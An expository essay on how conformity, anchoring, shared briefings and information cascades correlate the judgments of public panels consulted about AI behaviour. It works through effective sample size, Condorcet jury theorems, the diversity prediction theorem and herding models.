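# Conformity and correlated judgments when the public is asked what AI should value

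## How the public is asked about AI, and why its answers may not be independent

AI companies, governments and civic groups now ask samples of the public how AI systems should behave, including what a chatbot may say, when software may act without asking, and how fast the most capable models should advance. Researchers call any procedure for finding out what people want or value *preference elicitation*. It usually produces a measure of agreement, such as the share of a panel that backs a rule. Readers can treat that share as a count of people who each hold the view if the panelists reached it separately. But people in a room follow one another, and people who never meet may have read the same briefing or started from the same example, so agreement among eight in ten panelists can be much weaker evidence than it looks.

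Organisations act on these results. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company had about 1,000 people rank chatbot answers, then changed parts of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for turning public input into a written "constitution" and training a language model to follow it. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, joined a public deliberation on AI agents in November 2025, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. In Snohomish County, Washington, council members have said they will consider turning residents' proposals on government use of AI into law. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to make citizen deliberation central to international AI governance.

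The most ambitious recent call for public input concerns the pace of AI development. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published on 23 September 2026, the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang argue that competing AI labs and governments would do better by slowing down together, if each could trust the others to hold back. That trust would require verification and a witness credible to every side. They think a citizens' assembly could slow the race if it represented humanity's diversity and were independent of the leading labs and national governments. A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had sketched a quicker start, in which AI companies would put the same questions to hundreds of millions of chatbot users and slower human deliberation would revise the resulting draft.

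The September essay uses "independent" in the political sense, meaning that no lab or government controls the assembly. Statistical independence concerns how the members' judgments relate to one another. An assembly with no ties to any lab could still lack it if the members all followed the first confident speaker.

### Four ways of asking

A citizens' assembly involves the most contact between participants. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* explains that organisers choose members by lottery so that the group broadly resembles its community, and that the members learn, deliberate with facilitators and form collective recommendations. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes an assembly held in spring 2026. The organisers sent letters to thousands of residents, picked 29 of those who replied to match the county's demographics, and paid them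 $500 each. Over three weekends the members heard from AI experts, examined the county's existing AI tools in small groups, and acted out scenes such as a 911 caller stuck with an unhelpful automated operator. They posted their ideas on the classroom walls, and others added comments on sticky notes. On the last day they voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% to pass. By then the members had had three weekends to learn what the others thought. The council receives a list of recommendations and the level of support for each.

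James Fishkin originated the deliberative poll in 1988, in which participants discuss an issue but don't make a joint decision. A random sample answers a questionnaire, receives briefing materials with arguments for and against, talks in small moderated groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the same questions again. Participants hear each other's opinions but don't see each other's answers, which they give, in Fishkin's words, "in confidential questionnaires". In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on AI chatbots, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals. The groups met by video on a platform that managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet participants to speak (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). A control group of another 1,108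 people only filled in the two surveys.

The organiser of a deliberative poll gets two sets of private answers and the difference between them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* interprets the difference as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become more informed and engaged. That interpretation assumes that participants changed their answers because of the information and reasons they heard, not simply because they learned what the rest of the table thought. A control group helps establish that the event changed opinions, but not which part of the event changed them.

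Statement voting takes place online, without conversation. On Polis, the platform used for *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants read short statements, click agree, disagree or pass, and may add their own for others to vote on. They therefore see each other's opinions, but only as text. The organiser usually supplies some *seed statements* so that the first participants have something to vote on. Organisers can recruit a sample or open the vote to anyone; the Collective Constitutional AI exercise drew on roughly 1,000 Americans. The result is a large table of votes with many gaps. Software sorts the voters into opinion groups by how similarly they voted, and can rank the statements by *group-aware consensus*, a score that is high only when members of every group are likely to agree.

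In large surveys and rating tasks, people answer alone. Pollsters ask a large sample of people fixed questions, normally without briefing them, and get percentages back. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) regards such polling as a source of broad indicators only. Rating tasks collect more detail. In the OpenAI study described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), each participant saw up to 20 prompts from an imaginary user and ranked four possible chatbot answers to each. They then scored six supplied criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10, and could write and score their own criteria, which no other participant saw. This design leaves participants almost no way to influence one another directly. But everyone given the same prompt ranked the same four answers, and OpenAI lists as a limitation of the study that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback.

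### What independence means, and how it is lost

Judgments are *independent* when knowing one person's error or deviation does not help you predict another's. People can agree often and still judge independently. Suppose 80% of a population backs a rule and you question two strangers separately. They will give the same answer 68% of the time: 0.8 × 0.8 for two in favour, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for two against. But once you know the 80% figure, hearing the first answer does not help you guess the second. Suppose instead that the two had sat at the same discussion table. If learning that one opposes the rule justifies putting the chance that the other does too above 20%, their judgments are *correlated*. They tend to deviate together, so counting them gives you less information than counting the same number of independent judgments would.

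Some correlation comes from *social influence*, a change in one person's judgment caused by learning what others think. *Conformity* is moving toward others' position because it is theirs. Psychologists distinguish two motives for it. In *informational conformity*, a person treats other people's views as evidence. The Snohomish members included AI professionals and people who did not know what a large language model was, and the novices could reasonably have assumed that the professionals knew better. In *normative conformity*, a person goes along with the group to gain approval or avoid a quarrel.

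A secret ballot affects the two motives differently. It lets a member who went along to keep the peace vote as she really thinks, because nobody will find out how she voted. But a member who deferred to the software engineer has changed her mind, so she will vote his way in private too.

Persuasion is also social influence, but it differs from conformity. Someone who is persuaded changes their judgment because of an argument and would have done so had it been anonymous, whereas a conformist would have changed theirs on hearing the verdict without any argument. In practice, people usually hear a reason from a particular speaker, and they may not know whether the reason or the speaker changed their mind. *Social synchrony* is a looser term for judgments shifting together because people respond to one another.

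*Anchoring* is the pull of an initial number, example or wording on later answers. One group in Snohomish proposed that the county stop using any AI system whose audited error rate exceeded 15%; some members thought that too high and wanted something closer to 5%. If the first sheet on the wall had proposed 1%, members might have argued over quite different numbers, although nobody tested this. The assembly's organiser, Jillian Youngblood, stressed in HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* that members "start with a blank page". This removes the organiser's anchors, but participants can still set anchors for each other.

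A *common cause* is something that every participant encounters, such as a briefing or an expert, and that shifts their answers together, even if they have no contact with each other. In Snohomish, the county executive kept county staff away from the assembly, which a spokesperson said was to protect the independence of the process. Several members asked why they could not hear from the people they were writing policy for. All 29 members missed whatever the staff would have told them, so a step meant to protect the assembly's political independence may have made its members' answers less statistically independent.

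Survey answers also have common causes. The wording of the question is an obvious candidate, because a loaded phrase can sway many respondents the same way even if they have never met. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, but timing and samples may also account for part of the 22-point spread, so it doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

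*Apparent consensus* is measured agreement that exceeds what participants would show without conformity, anchoring or the choice of measure. The choice of measure does not depend on participants' psychology. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that the Snohomish assembly approved its recommendations "with strong consensus", meaning at least 80% of the vote. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments, got 79% and was listed in the final report under "broad support". If all 29 members voted, one more vote in favor would have qualified it as "strong consensus".

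### Four histories behind one figure

Organisers have put versions of the rule "an AI should always say it is an AI" to real panels. The Snohomish assembly passed one for the county's own AI communications, and the Meta forum had a proposal on whether chatbots should tell users they are talking to a bot. Suppose a panel of 50 people considers the rule, and at the end of the event 40 of them (80%) back it.

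The forty may have held that view before they arrived. One of them spent ten minutes explaining a bereavement to an automated phone line. Another teaches, and worries about pupils who confide in chatbots. A third thinks deception is wrong whether a person or a machine does it. If so, the discussion changed nothing, and a poll taken beforehand would also have given 80%.

Or fifteen people already held the view, and most of the others had never thought about it. The facilitator goes round the room. The first speaker, a confident man who works in software, supports the rule. The second is unsure but says she agrees. By the fifth person's turn, four people have spoken in favour, but their speeches mostly reflect the first man's opinion. Twenty-five people join the original fifteen in this way.

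In the third history, fifteen of the fifty people are in favour at first. All fifty then read the same briefing at home. It contains three stories of people cheated by voice bots and a passage on trust, but it leaves out the drawbacks. For example, it doesn't mention that users stop reading notices that appear too often, or that someone who has asked a chatbot to play a character in a story does not want it to keep breaking off to announce itself. The briefing persuades another twenty-five people without any discussion among them.

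The last history also starts from fifteen. During the discussion, a woman argues that people decide how much to confide, and how much to believe, according to who they think they are talking to, so a machine that hides what it is takes that decision away from them. Someone asks about a chatbot that is playing a character. She replies that it could say what it is once, before the story begins. Twenty-five people think it over and conclude that she is right, and they would have done so whoever had made the argument.

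All four histories end with 40 votes out of 50, and nobody could recover the history from that number. The ballots would be no help either, since they hold the same forty yeses. The histories would come apart only if someone had asked the panel earlier, or ran the event again under other conditions:

| History | Support at recruitment | New panel, different first speaker | New panel, balanced briefing |
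|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conviction | 40 of 50 | About 80% | About 80%, if the convictions are firm |
| Copying the first speaker | 15 of 50 | Possibly far lower | Still depends on who speaks first |
| One-sided briefing | 15 of 50 | About 80% | Probably lower |
| Persuasion by a good argument | 15 of 50 | About 80%, if someone makes the argument again | About 80%, if the argument survives the opposing case |

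Repeating the event is weaker protection than one might expect, because ten panels given the same slanted briefing would all land near 80%, and the result would look robust. A questionnaire at recruitment can identify convictions people formed separately, but it can't distinguish the effects of the briefing, copying and persuasion. Fishkin and Luskin, in *The Academic debate*, describe a deliberative poll with three questionnaires, the second of them on arrival. If people receive the briefing before they travel, a jump between the first and second questionnaires suggests the influence of the briefing or something else they read or heard at home, while a later jump suggests the influence of the event. The questionnaires still can't separate copying from persuasion, since both happen at the event. These two are also the hardest to tell apart in a live discussion, because the person with the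 good argument may well be the first to speak and the most confident.

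## What correlation does to the evidence in a majority or an average

If we know how strongly a panel's answers are correlated, we can calculate how much information the panel has lost, whatever caused the correlation. The calculation takes a few lines of algebra for an average but is harder for a majority vote, where a small correlation can cause a greater loss than a large one.

### How many people a correlated sample is worth

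Suppose n people answer a question, either on a numerical scale or with yes (1) or no (0), and an organiser takes the mean. Imagine repeating the whole exercise many times. Let σ² be the variance of one person's answer across the repetitions, and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's answers. The variance of a sum equals all the individual variances plus all the covariances. Here there are n variances of σ² each, and n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people with a covariance of ρσ² each. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so:

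variance of the mean = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If ρ is zero, this reduces to the familiar σ²/n. If it isn't, we can ask how many independent answers would give a mean with the same variance. Statisticians call that number the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 1 / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, so for any positive ρ the effective sample size rises towards 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

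| People asked | Effective size, ρ = 0.01 | Effective size, ρ = 0.05 | Effective size, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.8 | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 99.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

With a correlation of 0.05 between people's answers, which few people would notice in a scatter plot, 1,000 respondents provide about as much evidence as 20 independent ones. If 80% of them back a rule, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, compared with 2.5 points if their answers were independent. Recruiting 10,000 people instead would multiply the cost and add the equivalent of less than half an independent respondent.

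The organiser can't see any of this in the data from a single event. A shared influence shifts all the answers together, so the distances between them don't change and the spread looks normal. The expected sample variance is σ²(1 − ρ), slightly smaller than σ². In the 1,000-person example, an analyst who uses it to compute the standard error in the usual way will get a figure about seven times too small.

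Decision analysts studied the same problem in expert advice. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) modeled the sources' estimation errors jointly, mostly as multivariate normal, and found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

Matters are much better if the correlation stays within discussion groups. Say the n people sit in groups of m, and the groups have no contact and nothing else in common. Each person's answer now correlates with those of only m − 1 others. The relevant correlation is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups and not within them. Replacing n − 1 with m − 1 in the formula gives the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of the mean:

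design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 1,000 people in groups of ten with an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45 and the effective sample size is about 690. If the same correlation held across the whole sample, the effective size would be only about 20. With groups of ten, adding more groups increases the effective size without limit.

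But a design effect reflects only differences between groups. If all hundred groups read the same briefing, it shifts them together, and the intraclass correlation doesn't capture that shift. An organiser could therefore report a design effect of only 1.1 for a panel whose answers agree mostly because of the briefing.

### Majorities

The analysis of votes between two options starts from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its premises. The first is that one option is correct whatever the voters decide, which is far from obvious for questions about what AI should value. The second is that every voter has the same probability p, greater than one-half, of choosing the correct option. The third is that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. If these premises hold, the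 probability of a correct majority rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

If 1,001 voters judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, about 551 of them vote correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is wrong only if 500 or fewer vote correctly, which is more than three standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. If each voter were right 45% of the time, the majority would be right only about 0.1% of the time, so the theorem depends on its premise about competence as much as on its premise about independence.

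Suppose each voter is still right 55% of the time, but there is a 50% chance that they all follow the same headline, which is also right 55% of the time. Otherwise they judge independently. Overall, the majority is right with probability 0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about 77%. Having a million voters would barely improve this.

More realistically, people copy only some of the time. In a 1989 model by Boland, Proschan and Tong, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose the leader is right 55% of the time, and each of 1,001 voters independently has a one in five chance of copying the leader and otherwise makes their own judgment, which is also right 55% of the time. Each voter is then right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.64 if the leader is right, and 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 if the leader is wrong. In a crowd this large, the majority is almost certain to be right when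 the leader is right and wrong when the leader is wrong. The majority is therefore right 55% of the time, even though each voter ignores the leader four times out of five.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates the opinion-leader model into covariances and correlation coefficients, so that researchers can carry results from one way of modelling dependence to another. In the simple version above, where everyone is equally accurate, the correlation between two followers is the copying probability squared, or 0.2² = 0.04. This is much smaller than the 0.5 in the headline example, yet the majority is right much less often, 55% of the time against 77%.

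The timing of the copying explains this apparent paradox. The headline ruins half the votes and leaves the rest untouched, whereas the leader tilts every vote slightly, which is enough to matter when voters are only five points better than a coin. Had they been right 70% of the time on their own, a mistaken leader would have brought them down to 56%, and the majority of a large group would still have been right. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, credit Serguei Kaniovski with the general point that individual accuracy and pairwise correlation don't determine a majority's accuracy, because many patterns of voting fit the same two numbers. Effective sample size gives the variance of a mean exactly, but it is only a rough guide to whether a majority is right.

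Marcus Pivato proved a theorem, which Braha and de Aguiar also review, showing that large electorates can still find the truth even when their votes are correlated, if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. Correlations can meet this condition when they are mainly local, such as those between neighbours in a social network, or when they arise within separate discussion groups of a fixed size.

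### Why common evidence caps what a larger crowd can add

We should expect competent voters' votes to be correlated. Two good jurors tend to vote alike because both are responding to whether the defendant did it. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) therefore distinguishes unconditional independence from independence *given the truth*. Votes are independent given the truth if, once you know whether the defendant is guilty, one juror's vote doesn't help you predict another's. Condorcet's argument requires this second kind of independence, which means that the jurors' errors are unrelated.

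Any other common cause, such as the weather in Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, can also break this condition. Suppose jurors see more good in people on sunny days. Then even someone who knows the defendant is guilty can infer from one juror's "innocent" vote that the sun is probably out, and so that the next juror is more likely to be lenient too. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the weather still affects every juror.

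The natural repair is to require that judgments be independent given *all* their common causes: the truth, the weather, the witnesses and the briefing. This is very plausible as long as people don't influence each other directly, but it undermines the other premise, that jurors are competent. Holding every circumstance fixed means considering cases where a witness lies convincingly, and in those cases most jurors are more likely to be wrong than right. Adding jurors then makes a wrong verdict more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

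Dietrich and Spiekermann assume only that circumstances help voters more often than they mislead them. More exactly, accuracy must exceed one-half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups are then still more likely to be right, but that probability no longer approaches one. Its limit is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

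That limit can be very low. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) has an example in which a number t is drawn uniformly between some small ε and 1, and each voter then chooses the better candidate with probability t. If ε is 0.1, the average voter is right 55% of the time. The majority in a large electorate is right only when t exceeds one-half, which happens with probability 0.5/0.9, or about 55.6%. An electorate of ten million would therefore be right only about half a percentage point more often than a single voter.

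Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, analyse the courtroom case. Suppose the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, and every juror finds this evidence compelling. If you know the defendant is innocent and learn that the first ten jurors voted "guilty", you will expect the eleventh to do the same, because you can infer from their votes that the evidence is misleading. In the model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence, and each juror has a better than even chance of interpreting the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority matches the ideal observer's interpretation approaches 1, but the probability that the majority is correct approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

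When jurors all see the same evidence, no majority, however large, can make their verdict more reliable than that evidence. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and that the evidence points the right way 90% of the time whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. After a unanimous "guilty" from an enormous jury, the probability of guilt is 1 / [1 + (0.1/0.9)], or 90%, so a court that requires 95% can never convict.

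The same applies to the panel in which a one-sided briefing raised the number of supporters from 15 to 40. With 5,000 recruits instead of 50, the organiser would have learned more precisely how people respond to that briefing, but nothing about the drawbacks it left out.

A majority can still be well worth having despite the cap. Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes in the early 1990s and found conditions on average competence and overall dependence under which the majority is still more likely to be right than the average voter. Braha and de Aguiar summarise a later model of Ladha's in which the votes depend on a shared source of information. In that model, the majority keeps its advantage under broad conditions, but the advantage shrinks as the correlation rises.

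### Diversity and the error of an average

When people estimate a quantity, a neat identity connects the crowd's error to the disagreement within it. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls it the *diversity prediction theorem*. Let the estimates be x₁ to xₙ, their mean c and the true value θ. Write each person's error as (xᵢ − c) + (c − θ), square it, and take the average over everyone:

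average of (xᵢ − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − c)² + 2(c − θ) × average of (xᵢ − c) + (c − θ)²

The deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so the middle term vanishes. Rearranging gives:

(c − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates, which is their average squared distance from the mean. If the estimates are 40, 60 and 110 and the truth is 60, the mean is 70 and the crowd's squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 400, 0 and 2,500, which average 966.7. The squared distances from the mean are 900, 100 and 1,600, which average 866.7, and 966.7 − 866.7 = 100.

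Increasing diversity would reliably reduce the crowd's error only if the individual errors stayed the same. But diversity and average individual error are calculated from the same estimates, so changing an estimate can change both. Changing the 110 to 170 raises diversity to 3,266.7, but it raises the average individual error even more, so the crowd's squared error rises from 100 to 900. Changing it to 80 instead lowers diversity to 266.7 but makes the crowd's estimate exactly right.

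The identity is also no reason to defer to the crowd. It guarantees only that the mean does at least as well as the *average* individual. The person who said 60 was exactly right and would have been less accurate after switching to 70. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, objects to this use of the formula as an argument for intellectual modesty. Romaniega (2023) has a related complaint about a different result, the "diversity trumps ability" theorem. He thinks Page and Hélène Landemore misstate its hypotheses when they use it to defend democracy.

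The theorem also holds for any numbers at all, including numbers that people copied from each other. It can't detect dependence, since it describes one set of estimates after the fact. For that, one needs the expected error over many repetitions, which Page gives too:

expected squared error of the crowd = bias² + variance/n + covariance × (n − 1)/n

Here the variance is averaged over people and the covariance over pairs of people. If every pair has covariance ρσ², the last two terms add up to the variance of the mean derived earlier. The new term is the bias, the error that remains on average however often one repeats the exercise. A larger crowd reduces the variance term, but it can't remove a shared bias and barely changes the covariance term.

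A slanted briefing does the same damage to the crowd's estimate whether its effect counts as bias or covariance. Which one it counts as depends on whether the briefing would change if the consultation were repeated. If the organiser would use the same briefing every time, the effect is a bias, and correlation between answers won't reveal it. If another organiser might have written a different briefing, the effect varies between repetitions and shows up as covariance.

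### How rational people come to ignore what they know

Judgments can also become correlated among people who have separate information and no wish to fit in. Two economics papers explained how in 1992. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing in turn between restaurants A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private hint about which is better, and all the hints are equally reliable. Of the hints, 99 favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's hint favours B, but he can infer from her choice that hers favoured A. The two hints cancel, which leaves the 51% chance, so he goes to A too. He would have gone there whatever his hint was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision he did, as does everyone after. All 100 people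 eat at A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often this goes wrong. In their model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is right with probability p, and sees what earlier people did but not their signals. A later survey by the same three economists and Omer Tamuz, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol. In the example here, p is 0.7.

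Ann has only her own signal, so she follows it. If she adopts, Bob can tell that her signal was favourable. He then adopts too if his own signal is favourable. If his is unfavourable, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.

Carol sees two adoptions, and her own signal is unfavourable. Her signal cancels Ann's, which leaves Bob's choice as her only evidence. If the thing is good, Bob would adopt after Ann with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85. If it is bad, he would do so with probability 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65. Weighing 0.85 against 0.65, Carol puts the chance that it is good at 57%, and she adopts against her own signal. She would also have adopted with a favourable signal, so her choice reveals nothing about her signal. Dan, who is next, therefore faces the same problem and solves it in the same way, as does everybody after him. This pattern is called an *information cascade*. If Ann and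 Bob had made opposite choices, those choices would have cancelled and Carol would have started afresh in Ann's position.

The probability of ending in the right cascade follows directly. Suppose the thing is good. Ann adopts with probability p, and Bob then adopts with probability (1 + p)/2, so a correct cascade starts after two people with probability p(1 + p)/2. With probability p(1 − p) the two choose differently and the process restarts. Hence:

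probability of a correct cascade = [p(1 + p)/2] / [1 − p(1 − p)]

If each person's private signal is right with probability p = 0.7, people who decide in sequence settle on the right choice about 75% of the time, five points better than a person could do alone. For p = 0.55, they do so about 57% of the time. If 1,001 people with p = 0.55 vote simultaneously and in secret, their majority is right 99.9% of the time. If they decide one after another in public, nearly all of them make the same choice, and that choice is wrong 43% of the time.

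People in a cascade would do far better if they could see each other's signals. The pool of evidence would then keep growing, and later people would almost surely settle on the right choice. Learning stops in a cascade because people show only their conclusions. A group whose members take turns saying "I agree" comes close to the model's assumptions. If each member explains what they know that the others don't, the group is closer to the case where everyone sees the signals.

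Because a cascade contains so little information, it breaks easily. Even after a hundred adoptions in a row, one public signal as good as any single person's can make the next person consult their own signal again. Conformity that people maintain by punishing dissenters is much harder to break. One person with slightly better information also has a disproportionate influence. If Ann is known to be even a little more accurate than the rest, Bob and everyone else defer to her. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in the survey that the judges of the ancient Sanhedrin voted in inverse order of seniority, which keeps the most respected opinion from coming first.

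Banerjee also concluded that, before people know their place in the queue, they may all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. If signals are right 55% of the time and the first 101 people choose without seeing each other's choices, their majority would be right about 84% of the time. Everyone later could then use that majority instead of Ann's and Bob's two choices.

The model relies on people having few options. If they can answer on a continuous scale, and a slightly different signal leads to a slightly different answer, others can keep learning from each answer. Banerjee's full model still produces herds with a continuum of options, though only because near misses earn nothing. A little overconfidence also helps people learn. If Bob overrates his own signal and follows it when he ought to toss a coin, Carol gets two signals to work with. Economists have tested the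 theory in laboratories and in the field, where people don't calculate as perfectly as it assumes.

### When correlation helps

A correlated group is more accurate than an independent one if its members' errors tend to offset each other. For example, if three voters are each right two-thirds of the time and their judgments are independent, their majority is right with probability 20/27, or 74%. If two of them copy the third, the majority is right 67% of the time. But if exactly one voter is wrong on each question, and each voter is wrong on a third of the questions, the majority is always right. In that case, the correlation between any two voters is −0.5.

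In a large crowd, the average correlation between people's judgments can't be far below zero, because the variance of their mean can't be negative. ρ in the formula must therefore be at least −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.001 for 1,000 people. Yet an average correlation of −0.0005 would make their mean as precise as that of about 2,000 independent people. Quotas introduce a little negative correlation. If older people like a rule more than younger people do, and the organiser fixes how many of each to recruit, each older person chosen leaves fewer places for other older people.

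Recruiting contrarians does not make up for a lack of independent judgment. Braha and de Aguiar model voters who start without information and keep consulting each other and a few committed leaders, sometimes adopting the view they encounter and sometimes its opposite. If any tendency to adopt the opposite view persists, the accuracy of both individuals and the majority falls towards one-half as a fully mixed electorate grows. A voter who reverses an informed opinion discards information, just as a copier does. In the paper's simulations, networks with a few dominant hubs produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than ring or small-world networks.

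Positive correlation can be worth accepting if it comes with better judgment. Eleven independent people who are each right 55% of the time have a majority that is right 63% of the time. If a shared briefing raised each of them to 70% but made them all vote the same way, the majority would be right 70% of the time instead of 63%. With 1,001 people, the same briefing would lower the majority's accuracy from 99.9% to 70%. So members of a small assembly may have good reason to learn together when respondents to a large survey do not, provided the briefing improves their judgment. When most people's prior impressions mislead them, even a large crowd gains from a reliable common source.

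Correlation also helps with comparisons. Suppose each person rates two proposals, each rating has variance σ², and one person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.6 because some people mark generously and others harshly. The difference between the two ratings has variance 2σ²(1 − 0.6) = 0.8σ², compared with 2σ² if different people had rated each proposal. A shift shared by everyone also cancels out in comparisons. If a briefing raises everyone's ratings of all 38 proposals in a forum by one point, it distorts every average but leaves the ranking unchanged. Only a briefing that favours particular proposals could change their order.

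## Whether independence matters when there is no correct answer

Jury theorems concern questions that have a correct answer, and whether an AI system should always disclose that it is an AI may not be such a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the assumption that there are facts about which answer is correct the central philosophical commitment of jury theorems, and critics doubt that political and moral questions have such facts. The correct answer can depend on a standard that a society has built for itself rather than on a universal moral truth, as long as the standard existed before the vote. But the theorems don't apply when an answer is correct only because the procedure produced it, a case that Dietrich and Spiekermann explicitly exclude.

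The formula for effective sample size applies even when there is no correct answer, because it concerns only how much a panel's average would vary if the exercise were repeated. Whether that variation matters depends on the purpose of the average, which the organiser has to state.

### What an elicitation might be for

On the simplest view, people already have attitudes and the organiser records them. Ordinary polling usually assumes this, as does much of the training of language models on human ratings. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard training method treats conflicting ratings as noisy observations of a common ground truth. Error here is the gap between someone's answer and the attitude she held before anyone asked. Loaded wording and confident neighbours cause such errors. Even a good argument causes error if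 it changes her mind before she answers. An organiser who wants to record those prior attitudes should use the questionnaire from recruitment and ignore the one from the end of the event.

People asked to rate something sometimes have no preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same chatbot answer more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Among 44 cases in which repeat ratings differed by at least 15 points, the researchers attributed 25 to having no real preference and 14 to preferences made up on the spot. They had selected all 44 for inconsistency, so those shares don't apply to ratings in general. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority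 verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Inconsistent raters also tended to see less harm, so their errors don't simply cancel out. Part of that pattern could come from the rating scale, since someone who gives nearly every request 100 for harm has little room to be inconsistent.

Robert Luskin and his co-authors, who study deliberative polls, are after something that people may not have yet. A person's *full-consideration attitude* is the attitude she would hold with unlimited information and reflection, and they take it by definition to be the one that best fits her values and interests. On a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), let A be her present attitude and A* her full-consideration attitude. The *appropriateness* of her present attitude is its closeness to A*:

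appropriateness = 1 − |A − A*|

Suppose a person's answer, A, is 0.4, and the answer that matches what she would want, A*, is 0.7. Her error is A − A*, and appropriateness is 1 minus the size of that error, or 0.7. If a discussion moves her answer to 0.6, appropriateness rises to 0.9. Because everyone has their own A*, people can be wrong about what they themselves would want even if no single answer about AI is right for all of them. The formula for effective sample size then applies to these errors as it did to errors about a fact.

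By this standard, a good argument helps and a one-sided briefing usually distorts. But appropriateness depends only on where an attitude ends up, so someone who moves to 0.6 because the others at the table did gains as much as someone who moves there because of an argument. Conformity distorts here only if it tends to move people away from A*, which is likely when the group's view depends on who spoke first.

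A group's average can also be right while every member is wrong. Suppose two people would hold attitudes of 0.2 and 0.8 on full consideration, but each gives way to the other until both are at 0.5. Their mean is still correct, but each person is 0.3 away from the attitude she would hold on full consideration, and the results no longer show a real disagreement. Detecting this requires comparing both the mean and the spread of attitudes with what full consideration would produce.

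Nobody can observe A*. A move from 0.4 to 0.6 is an improvement if A* is 0.7 and a setback if it is 0.3, but the organiser sees the same two questionnaires in both cases. Luskin and his co-authors use A* as a conceptual reference point and rely on indirect signs, such as whether discussion groups routinely converge. A person may also have more than one A*. If unlimited reflection could lead someone to different views depending on which argument they met first, there is no single point from which to measure their error.

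Research on decision-making gives some reason to suspect this. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews experiments in which equivalent questions produced different preferences. In one, 67% of people choosing between two road-safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, especially when the choice is complex and unfamiliar.

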